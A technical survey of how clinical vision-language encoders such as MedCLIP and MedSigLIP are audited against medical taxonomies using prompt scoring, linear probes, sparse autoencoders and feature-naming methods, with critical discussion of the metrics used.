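# Auditing clinical vision-language encoders with concept-level metrics

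## What is audited, and against which medical standard?

A clinical vision-language encoder is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that maps both to vectors in a shared space. The vector for an image or text is called its representation, or embedding. A chest X-ray that shows fluid around the left lung should be closer in this space to the sentence "left pleural effusion" than to a sentence about a broken rib. Researchers use these encoders to search image archives, to classify images without training a new classifier for each disease, and to encode images for larger models that write reports.

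Most tests of these encoders count correct labels. An audit with concept-level metrics instead compares how an encoder's vectors are organised with how medical knowledge is organised. The concepts are the findings, structures, devices and diagnoses that clinicians name. The medical standard is usually an ontology, a formal list of concepts and the relations between them. Audits mainly use the ontology's taxonomy, the tree of "is a kind of" relations that puts rib fracture under fracture, and fracture under skeletal abnormality.

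### Contrastive training

The training method comes from medical imaging. *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) introduced ConVIRT, which learns from radiographs and the reports radiologists already write about them, so nobody has to label the images by hand. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a simplified version of ConVIRT trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

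A training step starts from a batch of $N$ image-text pairs. The image encoder turns image $i$ into a vector $\mathbf{v}_i$, and the text encoder turns text $i$ into a vector $\mathbf{u}_i$ of the same length. The training program then computes the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ of every image $i$ with every text $j$, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{v}_i^\top \mathbf{u}_j}{\|\mathbf{v}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{u}_j\|}$$

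Of these $N^2$ similarities, $N$ belong to true pairs. The image-to-text loss for pair $i$ is small when the true text beats the other texts in the batch:

$$\ell_i^{\text{image}} = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

The text-to-image loss $\ell_i^{\text{text}}$ has the same form with the roles exchanged: one text, and all the images in the batch as candidates. ConVIRT allows unequal weights for the two directions. CLIP weights them equally, hence the name symmetric contrastive loss:

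$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i} \left( \ell_i^{\text{image}} + \ell_i^{\text{text}} \right)$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates candidates with similar scores. In an invented batch of three, an image has similarity 0.6 with its own report and 0.3 and 0.1 with the other two. At $\tau = 0.07$, CLIP's starting value, the image's own report gets about 98.6 percent of the probability and the loss is close to zero. At $\tau = 1$ it would get only 43 percent.

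This formula does not use a taxonomy. It rewards an encoder for distinguishing one patient's report from the others in the batch, however the encoder arranges concepts to do so. It can even separate medically similar cases. If two patients in a batch both have a pleural effusion, the loss still pushes the first patient's image away from the second patient's report. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *MedCLIP*, call such cases false negatives and built their encoder to avoid them.

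After training, the encoder can classify images into categories it never had labels for, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns each prompt into a vector. The image encoder turns the image into a vector too, and the predicted class is the one whose prompt has the highest cosine similarity to the image. The wording of the prompts affects accuracy. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, by writing "A photo of a" before the class name, and a further 3.5 points by averaging the vectors of 80 prompts. Because a chest X-ray can show several findings at once, auditors accept every finding whose similarity is above a set threshold instead of choosing a single class, so their results depend on the threshold.

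### The encoders and the images

Five encoders recur in the audits. CLIP is the general-purpose baseline, and it is weak in medicine. When Wang and colleagues tested it on chest X-rays with five possible findings in equal numbers, it scored 20 percent, the same as guessing. Eslami, de Melo and Meinel (2021) produced PubMedCLIP in *Does CLIP Benefit Visual Question Answering in the Medical Domain as Much* by further training CLIP on more than 80,000 radiology images and captions from PubMed articles.

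MedCLIP, which reached 59 percent on that five-way test, replaces the all-or-nothing targets of the contrastive loss with graded ones. Software extracts the medical terms from each sentence and image label, then records which of 14 entity types are present as a list of ones and zeros. The cosine similarity of two such lists sets how close the image and sentence should be. An image labeled "effusion" and a sentence that mentions both effusion and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) have a similarity of $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, whereas the plain loss would treat them as a mismatch unless they came from the same patient.

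Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained *BiomedCLIP* on 15 million figures and captions from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles, using a text encoder specialised for biomedical language. A caption often describes the one thing an author wanted to show, whereas a radiology report is supposed to cover the whole image. Zhang and colleagues suspect this difference is why BiomedCLIP had lower recall than CLIP for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) when they retrieved published figures to match hospital images.

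The *MedGemma Technical Report* (Google Research and Google DeepMind, 2025) describes MedSigLIP, the most recent of the five. MedSigLIP is a version of SigLIP, a general encoder with 400 million parameters, further trained on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs. SigLIP's training loss treats each pair separately as a match or a mismatch. About 32.6 million of the medical pairs contain microscope images of small tissue patches. Only about 231,000, or 0.7 percent, are chest X-rays with reports, so the size of the medical training set is a poor guide to how much chest radiography the encoder was trained on.

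The chest X-rays come mainly from three collections. MIMIC-CXR holds about 377,000 images with free-text reports from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. CheXpert holds about 224,000 images from Stanford Hospital with labels for 14 observations. *PadChest-GR* (Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues, 2024) has only 4,555 studies, taken from the archive of a hospital in Alicante, Spain, but it describes each finding in its own sentence, and radiologists drew boxes around the findings they could localise.

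These origins affect what an audit can show. MedCLIP was trained on both American collections and MedSigLIP on MIMIC-CXR, so a score on MIMIC-CXR tests them on images and a reporting style from a hospital in their training data. PadChest-GR avoids that problem but has few examples of some findings. Only ten of its images are labelled pneumothorax (air between lung and chest wall), and the test set, a fifth of the studies, would include about two of them.

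### The medical standards

Medicine's main vocabularies were developed for different purposes and organize concepts into different trees, so the distance between two concepts depends on which vocabulary the auditor picks.

ICD-10, the tenth revision of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, is used to count causes of death and hospital admissions and, in many countries, for billing. Each code belongs to only one chapter so that each case has one place in the statistics. A pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) caused by tuberculosis falls in the chapter on infectious diseases, while one without a more specific cause falls in the chapter on the respiratory system, even though the two may look identical on an X-ray.

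SNOMED CT is designed for electronic patient records. It has several hundred thousand concepts, and a concept can have more than one parent, so bacterial pneumonia can be classified as both a lung disease and a bacterial infection. Besides these parent links, it records relations such as the site of a finding and the agent that causes it. RadLex, from the Radiological Society of North America, covers imaging terms for anatomy, devices, procedures and appearances such as ground-glass opacity, a hazy patch through which the vessels remain visible. Many RadLex terms describe how something looks on an image without specifying a disease.

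UMLS, the Unified Medical Language System of the US National Library of Medicine, links vocabularies of this kind to each other. It groups different names for the same meaning under a Concept Unique Identifier, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as one concept. Developers use it to attach standard concepts to large amounts of free text. For example, *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision-Language Pre-training* (Nie, He and colleagues, 2025) used it to tag 23 million image-text pairs from scientific articles and trained an encoder, ConceptCLIP, on the result. UMLS keeps the hierarchies of its source vocabularies, so an auditor who has matched a feature to a UMLS concept must still choose which hierarchy to compare it with.

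It also matters whether the standard was used in training. MedCLIP's graded targets come from UMLS terms, so auditing MedCLIP against UMLS is partly circular. But the 14 entity types form a flat list, so agreement with a hierarchy would still be informative.

In practice auditors often use the tree that comes with the images. Schaper, Di Folco and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Aligning Abstraction in Vision-Language Models with Medical Taxonomies*, cite ICD-10 and RadLex as examples of medical hierarchies but measure against the PadChest-GR labels, to which they added three abstract parent categories for a total of 117 nodes. One path from the top of that tree to a leaf runs:

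Pulmonary and Pleural Diseases → Pulmonary Patterns → Hyperinflated lung → Signs of air trapping

Each step narrows the concept, from a whole region of disease down to air trapping, in which air stays in the lungs after the patient breathes out. A path like this gives an auditor an expected order from general to specific. The full tree also gives a scale for mistakes. Calling air trapping "hyperinflated lung" is a small error, while calling a fracture a nodule is a large one, because the two are in different main branches. Whether the tree should be trusted as a standard is a separate question.

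### Outputs, geometry and features

An audit can examine a model's outputs, the geometry of its embeddings, or its internal features. The outputs are the labels and scores the model returns, and an auditor can test them just by running it. The geometry is the pattern of distances and angles between embedding vectors, so studying it requires access to the vectors. An auditor can check, for example, whether pleural effusion lies nearer to pleural thickening than to scoliosis, or whether general and specific terms follow the order of the tree. Internal features are the components that make up a vector, either single directions in the embedding space or the units of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector as a few active units out of many.

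An encoder can classify accurately and still have poor geometry, because zero-shot classification uses only the similarities between images and prompts, not the relative positions of the prompts for a parent concept and its child. Schaper and colleagues measured both accuracy and geometry. MedSigLIP had the best F1 score of the five encoders (a measure that combines missed findings and false alarms), at 22 percent, and PubMedCLIP the worst, at 10 percent. Agreement with the taxonomy's general-to-specific order, where 1 is perfect and −1 a complete reversal, averaged 0.72 for PubMedCLIP and −0.17 for MedSigLIP. The agreement varied widely from path to path, with standard deviations of 0.38 and 0.55, so the exact values are not very reliable, but ranking the encoders by accuracy would have misjudged their geometry.

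For internal features a little algebra makes the point. Suppose an auditor writes an image vector as a sum of features, $\mathbf{v} = \sum_k a_k \mathbf{d}_k$, where $\mathbf{d}_k$ is the direction of feature $k$ and $a_k$ its strength in this image. Up to a scaling by length, its similarity to a prompt $\mathbf{u}$ is

$$\mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{u} = \sum_k a_k\, (\mathbf{d}_k^\top \mathbf{u})$$

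and the classification depends on the total alone. One feature for effusion could produce that total. So could twenty features that each carry a small part of the concept, or a feature for some device that tends to accompany the disease.

Results from breast ultrasound are consistent with this. In *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026) compared a CLIP encoder with a version also trained to predict clinical descriptors of the image. AUROC, the chance that a malignant image receives a higher score than a benign one, was 93.5 percent without the concept training and 93.6 percent with it. It would be impossible to tell from those two figures alone which encoder had learned the descriptors.

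Outputs can also understate what an encoder holds. Radford and colleagues found that on most datasets zero-shot CLIP trailed a simple classifier, trained with labels on the same image vectors, by 10 to 25 percent, so the vectors held information that the prompts did not retrieve. Adding a language model can widen the gap. MedGemma generates text from images processed by the MedSigLIP encoder. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026), MedSigLIP alone, choosing among the same class names, beat MedGemma on all four skin-image datasets, by 10 percentage points on average. Both had accuracy below 30 percent on three of the four, but a wrong answer from MedGemma is still weak evidence that its encoder lacks the concept.

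### Two meanings of mechanism

Audits of this kind often aim to find out whether an encoder separates mechanisms, and the word has two meanings.

A disease mechanism is the causal process in the patient that produces a finding, and findings that look similar can have different causes. To balance the PadChest-GR sample, Coelho de Castro and colleagues grouped similar labels, and their "Nodule" group includes calcified granulomas (100 images), nipple shadows (68), pulmonary masses (24) and blood vessels pointing at the detector (5). A granuloma is usually the scar of an old inflammation, a mass may be cancer, and a nipple is normal anatomy, but all of them can appear as a round white spot. The team left out diagnoses such as pneumonia because a radiologist needs clinical context beyond the image to make them.

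MedCLIP distinguished COVID from non-COVID images with an accuracy of about 80 to 85 percent, although its training data contained no COVID-positive images. This was possible because the prompts described the disease's appearance, as patchy ground-glass opacity or consolidation towards the outer and lower parts of the lungs. Another disease with the same appearance would match these prompts equally well.

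A model mechanism is the process in the network by which something in the input drives a feature and that feature changes the output. A feature that auditors have named "pneumothorax" might respond to the thin line of the collapsed lung's edge, or to the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. In the second case the drain is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label without being the pathology. An auditor who looked only at which images activate the feature most would give it the same name in both cases.

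"Separating mechanisms" can therefore mean distinguishing different causes in patients or different routes through the network, and an encoder can do one without the other. A feature that reliably detects round white spots and nothing else has a clear model mechanism but does not distinguish the nipple shadow from the tumour. Conversely, two features might correctly separate granulomas from cancers on every test image because the cancer patients came from a different hospital, whose scanner prints a different marker in the corner of the film.

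## How are clinical concepts found inside an encoder and named?

An auditor with a list of concepts can look for each one in the encoder by comparing images with text prompts or by training a small classifier on labelled images. Neither method will find concepts missing from the list. Sparse autoencoders instead break the encoder's vectors into features first, and the auditor then has to work out what each feature stands for.

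### Scoring images against written concepts

Prompt scoring applies zero-shot classification to a long list of concepts and keeps the similarity between an image and each concept's phrase as the image's score for that concept. MONET, a dermatology encoder, was trained on 105,550 skin images with descriptions from the medical literature. Its concept scores were then used to audit image collections and classifiers without needing doctors to annotate every image.

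Han, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, took the idea to chest X-rays on a much larger scale. Their encoder learned from 873,342 pairs of X-rays and reports with the contrastive loss. A language model then cut reports into short observations such as "tiny left pleural effusion", 368,294 of them after the team removed duplicates. An image with vector $\mathbf{v}$ gets a score $c_k = \cos(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{u}_k)$ for each observation $k$. A separate text-only language model also turns each observation into a vector $\mathbf{e}_k$ of 4,096 numbers, and CLEAR combines these vectors using the scores as weights:

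$$\mathbf{z} = \sum_k c_k\, \mathbf{e}_k$$

The new vector $\mathbf{z}$ replaces the original image vector. To test for a finding, the same language model embeds a prompt as $\mathbf{t}$, and up to scaling the similarity is

$$\mathbf{z}^\top \mathbf{t} = \sum_k c_k\, (\mathbf{e}_k^\top \mathbf{t})$$

Each observation's contribution is its match score with the image multiplied by its closeness in meaning to the prompt. An auditor can sort the contributions to find the largest. But every score is computed from the same 768 numbers in the image vector, so fifty observations that all point to pleural effusion are not fifty independent pieces of evidence.

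Some concepts are much easier to detect this way than others. On PadChest, the supplement to *CLEAR* reports an AUROC of 0.966 for pleural effusion and 0.941 for pulmonary mass, but 0.650 for hyperinflated lung and 0.514 for air trapping, where guessing gives 0.5. Hyperinflated lung and air trapping are neighbours on the PadChest-GR taxonomy path described earlier. An auditor who used these scores to check that path would be relying on scores that detect air trapping barely better than guessing.

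Prompts also have to cope with negation. Radiology reports are full of statements such as "no pleural effusion", and CLEAR's bank keeps them as observations. The two referees, whose comments appear in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*, both raised this. One asked how far results moved under small changes of wording. The other found no code that handled negation and doubted that a model could do it reliably by itself. Han and colleagues replied that the code compares each image with a positive prompt $\mathbf{t}_+$ ("atelectasis") and a negative one $\mathbf{t}_-$ ("no atelectasis"):

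$$P = \frac{e^{\text{sim}(\mathbf{x},\, \mathbf{t}_+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(\mathbf{x},\, \mathbf{t}_+)} + e^{\text{sim}(\mathbf{x},\, \mathbf{t}_-)}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the image's vector. The result is only good for ranking, although it looks like a probability. Similarities of 0.30 and 0.20 give 0.525, and in practice nearly all outputs fell between 0.45 and 0.53.

The team then tried six pairs of wordings, including "absence of atelectasis" and "negative for atelectasis". The AUROC averaged over findings varied by 0.014 to 0.029, depending on the test set. With a different language model in the second step, it varied by as much as 0.12. Three radiologists also checked 15 negated observations against their source reports and found none reversed.

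This answers the question about wording better than the one about negation. The ranking depends only on the difference $\mathbf{t}_+ - \mathbf{t}_-$. If the vector for "no atelectasis" were a weaker version of the vector for "atelectasis", the difference would still point towards atelectasis and the AUROC could still be good. The 15 observations test the extraction of text from reports, which happens before any image is scored. One result in the supplement suggests that at least some encoders handle negation poorly. CheXzero, an earlier encoder trained on chest X-ray reports, had an AUROC of 0.139 for the label "No finding" on a Vietnamese test set, so it mostly ranked abnormal images above normal ones. On another collection, where the label was "normal", its AUROC was 0.632. An encoder that responded to "finding" and ignored "no" would behave like this, although the two collections differ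 in other ways too. CLEAR scored 0.693 and 0.681 on the same two labels.

The second referee also objected to the claim that every prediction was "traceable" to radiological observations, since the scores reflect similarity between vectors and nobody had checked that the observations could be located in the image. Han and colleagues agreed and revised the text to say that a prediction can be decomposed into weighted contributions, as the formula above does.

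### Linear probes

When labelled images are available, an auditor can look for a concept without any prompt. A linear probe is a classifier with one weight per number in the embedding:

$$P(y = 1 \mid \mathbf{v}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{v} + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ and leaves the encoder frozen. If the probe does well on new patients, the embedding holds information that predicts the label, and $\mathbf{w}$ is the direction that carries it.

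Radford and colleagues found that trained classifiers usually beat prompts on the same vectors, and this can hold for chest X-rays too. With prompts, plain CLIP had an AUROC of 0.565 for pleural effusion on PadChest, hardly better than guessing. A probe trained on CLIP's image vectors from MIMIC-CXR reached 0.762 on CheXpert. The test images differ, so the size of the gap is only approximate.

A probe is named after its training label, but its direction may track something else that occurs with that label. Han and colleagues trained probes on MIMIC-CXR for enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the heart and the central part of the chest. Both encoders did worse with the probes than with prompts, despite the added supervision. CheXzero's AUROC fell from 0.896 to 0.728, and CLEAR's fell to 0.727. Because CLEAR's probe works on $\mathbf{z}$, the team could multiply its weights by each observation's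 vector and list the observations that mattered most. The top ones were about atelectasis, which often occurs with the enlarged cardiomediastinum label in MIMIC-CXR.

Han and colleagues then kept only the 49,167 observations about the mediastinum, rebuilt $\mathbf{z}$ from them and retrained the probe. The AUROC rose to 0.784, and the most important observations now described the mediastinum and the aorta. This is good evidence that atelectasis had confounded the probe, but weaker evidence that the filter removed atelectasis from the input. The remaining scores still come from the same 768 numbers, so a probe could in principle recover atelectasis from them, though less easily. The new top observations were also almost certain to describe this region, because the filter had kept only observations about the mediastinum or its surroundings.

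### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is trained on the embeddings of many images, without prompts or labels. It learns a large set of directions such that each embedding can be rebuilt from a few of them. Researchers hope these directions correspond to things a person could name.

Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MEDSAE*, trained one on the image vectors of MedCLIP, using CheXpert. They first subtracted the average vector and rescaled the rest to a standard average length. For an embedding $\mathbf{x}$ with $d = 512$ numbers, the encoder of the autoencoder computes $m = 8{,}192$ activations, sixteen for every number in the input:

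$$\mathbf{z} = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}_{enc}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{pre}) + \mathbf{b}_{enc}\right)$$

In this formula $\mathbf{z}$ stands for the feature activations. ReLU sets every negative value to zero, so a feature is either off or positively active. The decoder rebuilds the embedding from the active features:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{dec}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{pre}$$

Each column of $\mathbf{W}_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature, the $\mathbf{d}_k$ of the earlier sum $\mathbf{v} = \sum_k a_k \mathbf{d}_k$, and its activation is the strength $a_k$. Training minimises

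$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{z}\|_1$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises the sum of the activations. Without the second term, the autoencoder could spread each image over thousands of features, and nothing would push it towards readable ones. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. With the chosen setting, about 16 of the 8,192 features (0.2 percent) were active for a typical image, and the reconstruction kept 98 percent of the variance. About 30 percent of the features never became active.

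Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, applied a different design to a much wider range of images, with 909,873 slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans at ten institutions. Instead of using a penalty term, their autoencoder keeps only the strongest activations, a fixed number per image on average, and sets the rest to zero. It also rebuilds the embedding from progressively larger groups of features, for example the first 128, the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 8,192, which pushes broad features to the front. For one of the encoders, the median feature in the first group was active on about 40,000 images, compared with about 1,200 for the median feature in the last group.

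Wesp and colleagues trained autoencoders on embeddings from BiomedParse, a biomedical model, and DINOv3, a general model that learned from images without text. Across 32 settings per model, the autoencoders' features explained 89 to 94 percent of the variance in BiomedParse's embeddings and 65 to 84 percent in DINOv3's. As a control, they also trained autoencoders on the output of an untrained BiomedParse with random weights. These explained 59 to 92 percent of the variance, but their AUROC for recognising anatomy was only 0.61 to 0.65, compared with more than 0.90 for the dense embeddings of both trained models. Autoencoders can reconstruct meaningless vectors well, so good reconstruction is necessary for trusting their features but is not evidence that the features mean anything.

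### From a feature to a name

After training, a feature is a column of numbers and a list of images that activate it. Researchers have tried several ways to assign each feature a clinical term.

Haque, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *MEDCONCEPT*, matched features to a vocabulary. Their encoder is Merlin, which handles three-dimensional CT scans of the abdomen and has its own text encoder. They collected anatomical and disease terms from UMLS, added synonyms with ChatGPT, and embedded every term. The name of feature $j$, with decoder column $\mathbf{w}_j$, is the term $t_i$ whose vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ has the highest cosine similarity to it:

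$$\hat{t}_j = \arg\max_{t_i}\; \frac{\mathbf{w}_j^\top \mathbf{e}_i}{\|\mathbf{w}_j\|\,\|\mathbf{e}_i\|}$$

This takes little work and yields standard terms that an auditor can look up in an ontology. The step doesn't check whether the names are right, so Haque and colleagues assess them afterwards against patients' reports. Each feature gets exactly one term, as they write, but several features can share a term and many terms may go unused.

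The rule always assigns a name, even when no term in the vocabulary fits. Suppose a feature responds to the edge of the scanner table, but the vocabulary has only abdominal terms. If "abdominal wall" has the highest similarity, at just 0.08, the feature is still called "abdominal wall". A list of names wouldn't show that this match is much weaker than one with a similarity of 0.60.

Renzulli and colleagues named the features from images instead. They gave the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma the 15 images that activated a feature most and 15 from the middle of its activation range, and asked what concept the images shared. The prompt allowed answers about image quality, positioning or devices, so the model could also name artefacts. To check each description, they gave it to MedGemma with 30 random images that activated the feature and 30 that did not, and asked which images fitted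 the description, a test where guessing would score 50 percent.

The autoencoder's features produced 21 different descriptions with at least 70 percent accuracy, compared with two for the raw numbers of the MedCLIP embedding. The most accurate, at 82 percent, was "Severe pulmonary edema with significant air trapping and subcutaneous emphysema". Others were simpler, such as "Pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly", and several included lines or devices along with the disease. The features were also slightly more selective than the raw numbers on a separate measure based on labels.

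The comparison of 21 with two somewhat overstates the autoencoder's advantage, because the autoencoder has 8,192 features and the embedding has only 512 numbers. If every unit was tested, about 0.26 percent of the features and 0.39 percent of the raw numbers succeeded. A judge who guessed on 60 images would reach 70 percent about once in 750 attempts, so roughly 5,700 live features would yield seven or eight successes by chance. The highest scores are well above what guessing would be expected to produce, but those at the threshold are less certain. Testing the same descriptions on new images would show how many pass again.

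A low score is also hard to interpret. MedGemma both writes the description and judges it, and on skin images it did worse than its own image encoder alone. A feature that responds perfectly to a thin pneumothorax line might still score low because MedGemma cannot detect the line. Many of the 30 "positive" images may also have contained little of the concept, because an image counted as activating if the feature was even slightly above zero.

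Wesp and colleagues set an easier task. For each feature, they picked five varied images from the 20 that activated it most. A larger version of MedGemma, with 27 billion parameters, described what the five images had in common, also using metadata such as scan type, anatomy and age. In a separate run, the same model received the same images with five descriptions, the true one and four taken at random from other features, and ranked the descriptions by fit. The true description's average rank was 1.48 for BiomedParse and 1.26 for DINOv3, compared with 3 for random ranking. It ranked first for 70 of 100 BiomedParse features and 83 of 100 DINOv3 features.

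These results are strong, but they support only a limited claim. The 100 tested features ranked highest on the team's own score, which rewards features whose top images show the same few organs. The deepest group alone held more than 2,300 features per model that were more coherent than chance, and most of those were not tested. A random distractor may describe a knee when the images show a liver, in which case even an imprecise name is enough to choose correctly. The judge also never sees images that don't activate the feature. A feature for the left kidney could therefore pass under the name "abdominal CT", since that description fits its five images and the distractors do not. Renzulli and colleagues' test, though noisy, would tend to expose such a name, because the non-activating images would include other abdominal CTs. The scans also show only normal anatomy, so the experiment does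 not test names for diseases.

Wesp and colleagues tested the names by using them to search for images. A language model received the query "Axial CT of the abdomen and retroperitoneum in an elderly patient", chose features whose descriptions matched, and searched for images with those features active. DINOv3's features retrieved abdominal CTs. BiomedParse's features retrieved images of the chest, because it had no feature for abdominal CT alone. The test used only one query, but it checks whether names can be used to find the right images, not just whether they fit images already chosen.

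### When image and text vectors do not line up

Similarity naming, unlike description by a second model, assumes that a direction in the image vectors means the same thing in the text vectors. Haque and colleagues acknowledge that any misalignment between the two carries over into their concept names. Measurements from 2026 suggest that the misalignment can be large in medicine, although none tests naming directly.

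The best-known form is the modality gap. In encoders trained like CLIP, images and texts tend to occupy separate regions of the shared space, even when they describe the same thing. Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, measure the gap as the distance between the average image vector $\boldsymbol{\mu}_v$ and the average text vector $\boldsymbol{\mu}_t$. The gap was smaller in BiomedCLIP and MedSigLIP than in the general encoders CLIP and SigLIP. Shifting the image and text vectors towards each other usually improved linear probes that used both, but closing the gap completely sometimes reduced accuracy.

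For naming, the gap matters less than one might expect. Write each text vector, scaled to length 1, as the average plus its own deviation, $\mathbf{e}_i = \boldsymbol{\mu}_t + \boldsymbol{\delta}_i$. Its match with a feature is then

$$\mathbf{w}_j^\top \mathbf{e}_i = \mathbf{w}_j^\top \boldsymbol{\mu}_t + \mathbf{w}_j^\top \boldsymbol{\delta}_i$$

The first part is the same for every term, so it cannot change which term ranks first. But it shifts all the similarities up or down together, which makes it hard to set a minimum below which the auditor should leave a feature unnamed. A top similarity of 0.1 might mean a bad match, or a good match whose score is lowered by a wide gap.

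The choice of name therefore depends on the deviations, which can be small. Restrepo and colleagues measure how tightly vectors bunch together by $R$, the length of the average of all the unit vectors. An $R$ of 0 means that they point in all directions, and 1 means that they are identical. Deviations from the average make up $1 - R^2$ of the squared length. For MIMIC-CXR texts, $R$ is 0.915 in CLIP and 0.899 in BiomedCLIP, so the deviations make up 16 and 19 percent. In MedSigLIP, $R$ is 0.726 and they make up 47 percent. Single vocabulary terms may spread out differently from reports, but with encoders whose vectors bunch more tightly, an auditor should expect many terms to match the same feature almost equally well.

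Whether the deviations of images and texts agree is what the Spectral Alignment Score measures. Gambetti, Soares and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Alignment*, subtract the averages first, which removes the modality gap. They then find the axes along which the image vectors vary most. For each axis $k$, they calculate the correlation $\rho_k$ between the positions of the images and those of their paired texts, and average the results with the images' variance $\lambda_k$ as weight:

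$$S_{\text{image} \to \text{text}} = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k\, |\rho_k|}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

In the main setting, the sum covers only the top tenth of the axes. The same calculation with the text's axes gives a score in the other direction, and the Spectral Alignment Score is the mean of the two. A score of 1 means images and texts vary together along the main axes.

Thirteen general encoders averaged 0.602 on captioned everyday photographs and 0.256 on medical images. On the medical data, recovering the images' main axes from the texts was also easier than the reverse, with a difference of 0.049. Gambetti and colleagues interpret this as a sign that medical images hold more structure than their reports. But they also suggest that reports contain stock phrases and qualifiers with no visual counterpart, and say that their experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

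PubMedCLIP's scores are the most relevant to audits. It scored 0.612 on ROCO, a collection of captioned radiology images from medical articles that resembles its training material, and 0.067 on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of hospital X-rays. Even with the same encoder and vocabulary, a feature name based on similarity could be reasonable for the journal images and close to arbitrary for the hospital X-rays. MedCLIP and MedSigLIP, whose training data included hospital reports, may do much better, but Gambetti and colleagues did not include them. Before trusting names based on similarity, an auditor can calculate the score from the paired images and reports in the collection under study, without any labels.

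## Does each clinical concept have its own internal feature?

Ideally, each feature of an encoder would represent one clinical concept, and each concept would have one feature. But a feature may respond to several concepts (low monosemanticity), or a concept may be spread over many features (concept fragmentation). The score an auditor uses to detect one concept may also pick out images of a different one (co-prediction).

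These problems need separate measures because an encoder can have one without the others. If four features respond only to pleural effusion, each is monosemantic, but the concept is still fragmented.

### How many concepts does a feature respond to?

Renzulli and colleagues measured monosemanticity in their MedCLIP autoencoder with a balanced set of CheXpert images, 200 for each label. For every feature $i$ and label $j$ they calculated the correlation $\rho_{ij}$ between the feature's activation and the presence of the label. They then turned each feature's correlations into shares that add up to 1, and took the entropy of the shares:

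$$p_{ij} = \frac{|\rho_{ij}|}{\sum_k |\rho_{ik}|}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{ij} \log_2 p_{ij}$$

The entropy is 0 if a feature correlates with only one label. With 14 labels, it reaches its maximum of $\log_2 14$, about 3.81 bits, when the feature correlates equally with all of them. The autoencoder's features averaged 2.25 bits, and the raw numbers of the MedCLIP embedding averaged 2.38. A feature that correlated equally with about 4.8 labels ($2^{2.25}$) would have an entropy of 2.25 bits, and 2.38 bits corresponds to about 5.2 labels. By this measure, the autoencoder's features are only slightly more specific than the raw numbers.

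Even this small difference may overstate the autoencoder's advantage. Renzulli and colleagues tried several configurations of the autoencoder and kept the one with the lowest entropy on these same images, whereas the raw embedding had only one version. Choosing the configuration on half of the images and reporting the entropy on the other half would show how much of the gap comes from this selection.

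The entropy values are also hard to interpret on their own. Renzulli and colleagues describe the labels as one-hot, which normally means that each image has exactly one. If so, a feature's correlations with 14 equally common labels must add up to zero. A perfect effusion detector, active on every effusion image and no other, would have a correlation of 1 with effusion and $-1/13$ with each of the other labels. The formula ignores the sign, so effusion would get half of the total and the other 13 labels would share the rest, giving an entropy of 2.85 bits. A feature as specific as possible would therefore score worse than either reported average.

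There are at least two possible explanations. Many CheXpert images have several labels, and if the test set includes such images, a perfect detector could score much lower. Alternatively, the software may have used natural logarithms instead of the base-2 logarithms in the formula. The maximum would then be 2.64, a perfect detector would score 1.98, and both averages would fall between those values. The autoencoder has the lower entropy either way, but it is unclear how close its features come to the ideal.

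Dividing by the total also hides how strong the correlations are. A feature with a correlation of 0.60 with effusion and 0.05 with every other label has the same entropy as one with correlations of 0.06 and 0.005, which barely tracks effusion. An auditor should therefore report the highest correlation next to the entropy. In Renzulli and colleagues' experiments, this correlation tended to be higher in autoencoders that reconstructed the embeddings better. Entropy usually fell as the autoencoders became sparser, but rose again past a certain point.

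Finally, the entropy can only be as fine-grained as the labels. CheXpert has a single label for pleural effusion, whatever its side or size. Of the 21 distinct descriptions that passed Renzulli and colleagues' naming test, four describe a right-sided pleural effusion. Two of these also mention loculation (fluid trapped in separate pockets), one mentions an underlying lung opacity, and one mentions pulmonary edema. The features with these four descriptions could all have low entropy, and the average would not show that they share a concept.

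### How many features does a concept use?

*Auditing Clinical Concept Fragmentation in Sparse Medical Vision–Language Representations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces the Concept Fragmentation Score (CFS), the effective number of sparse features that represent each supported clinical concept. "Supported" presumably means that the data contain enough examples of the concept. The abstract does not give the formula for the score.

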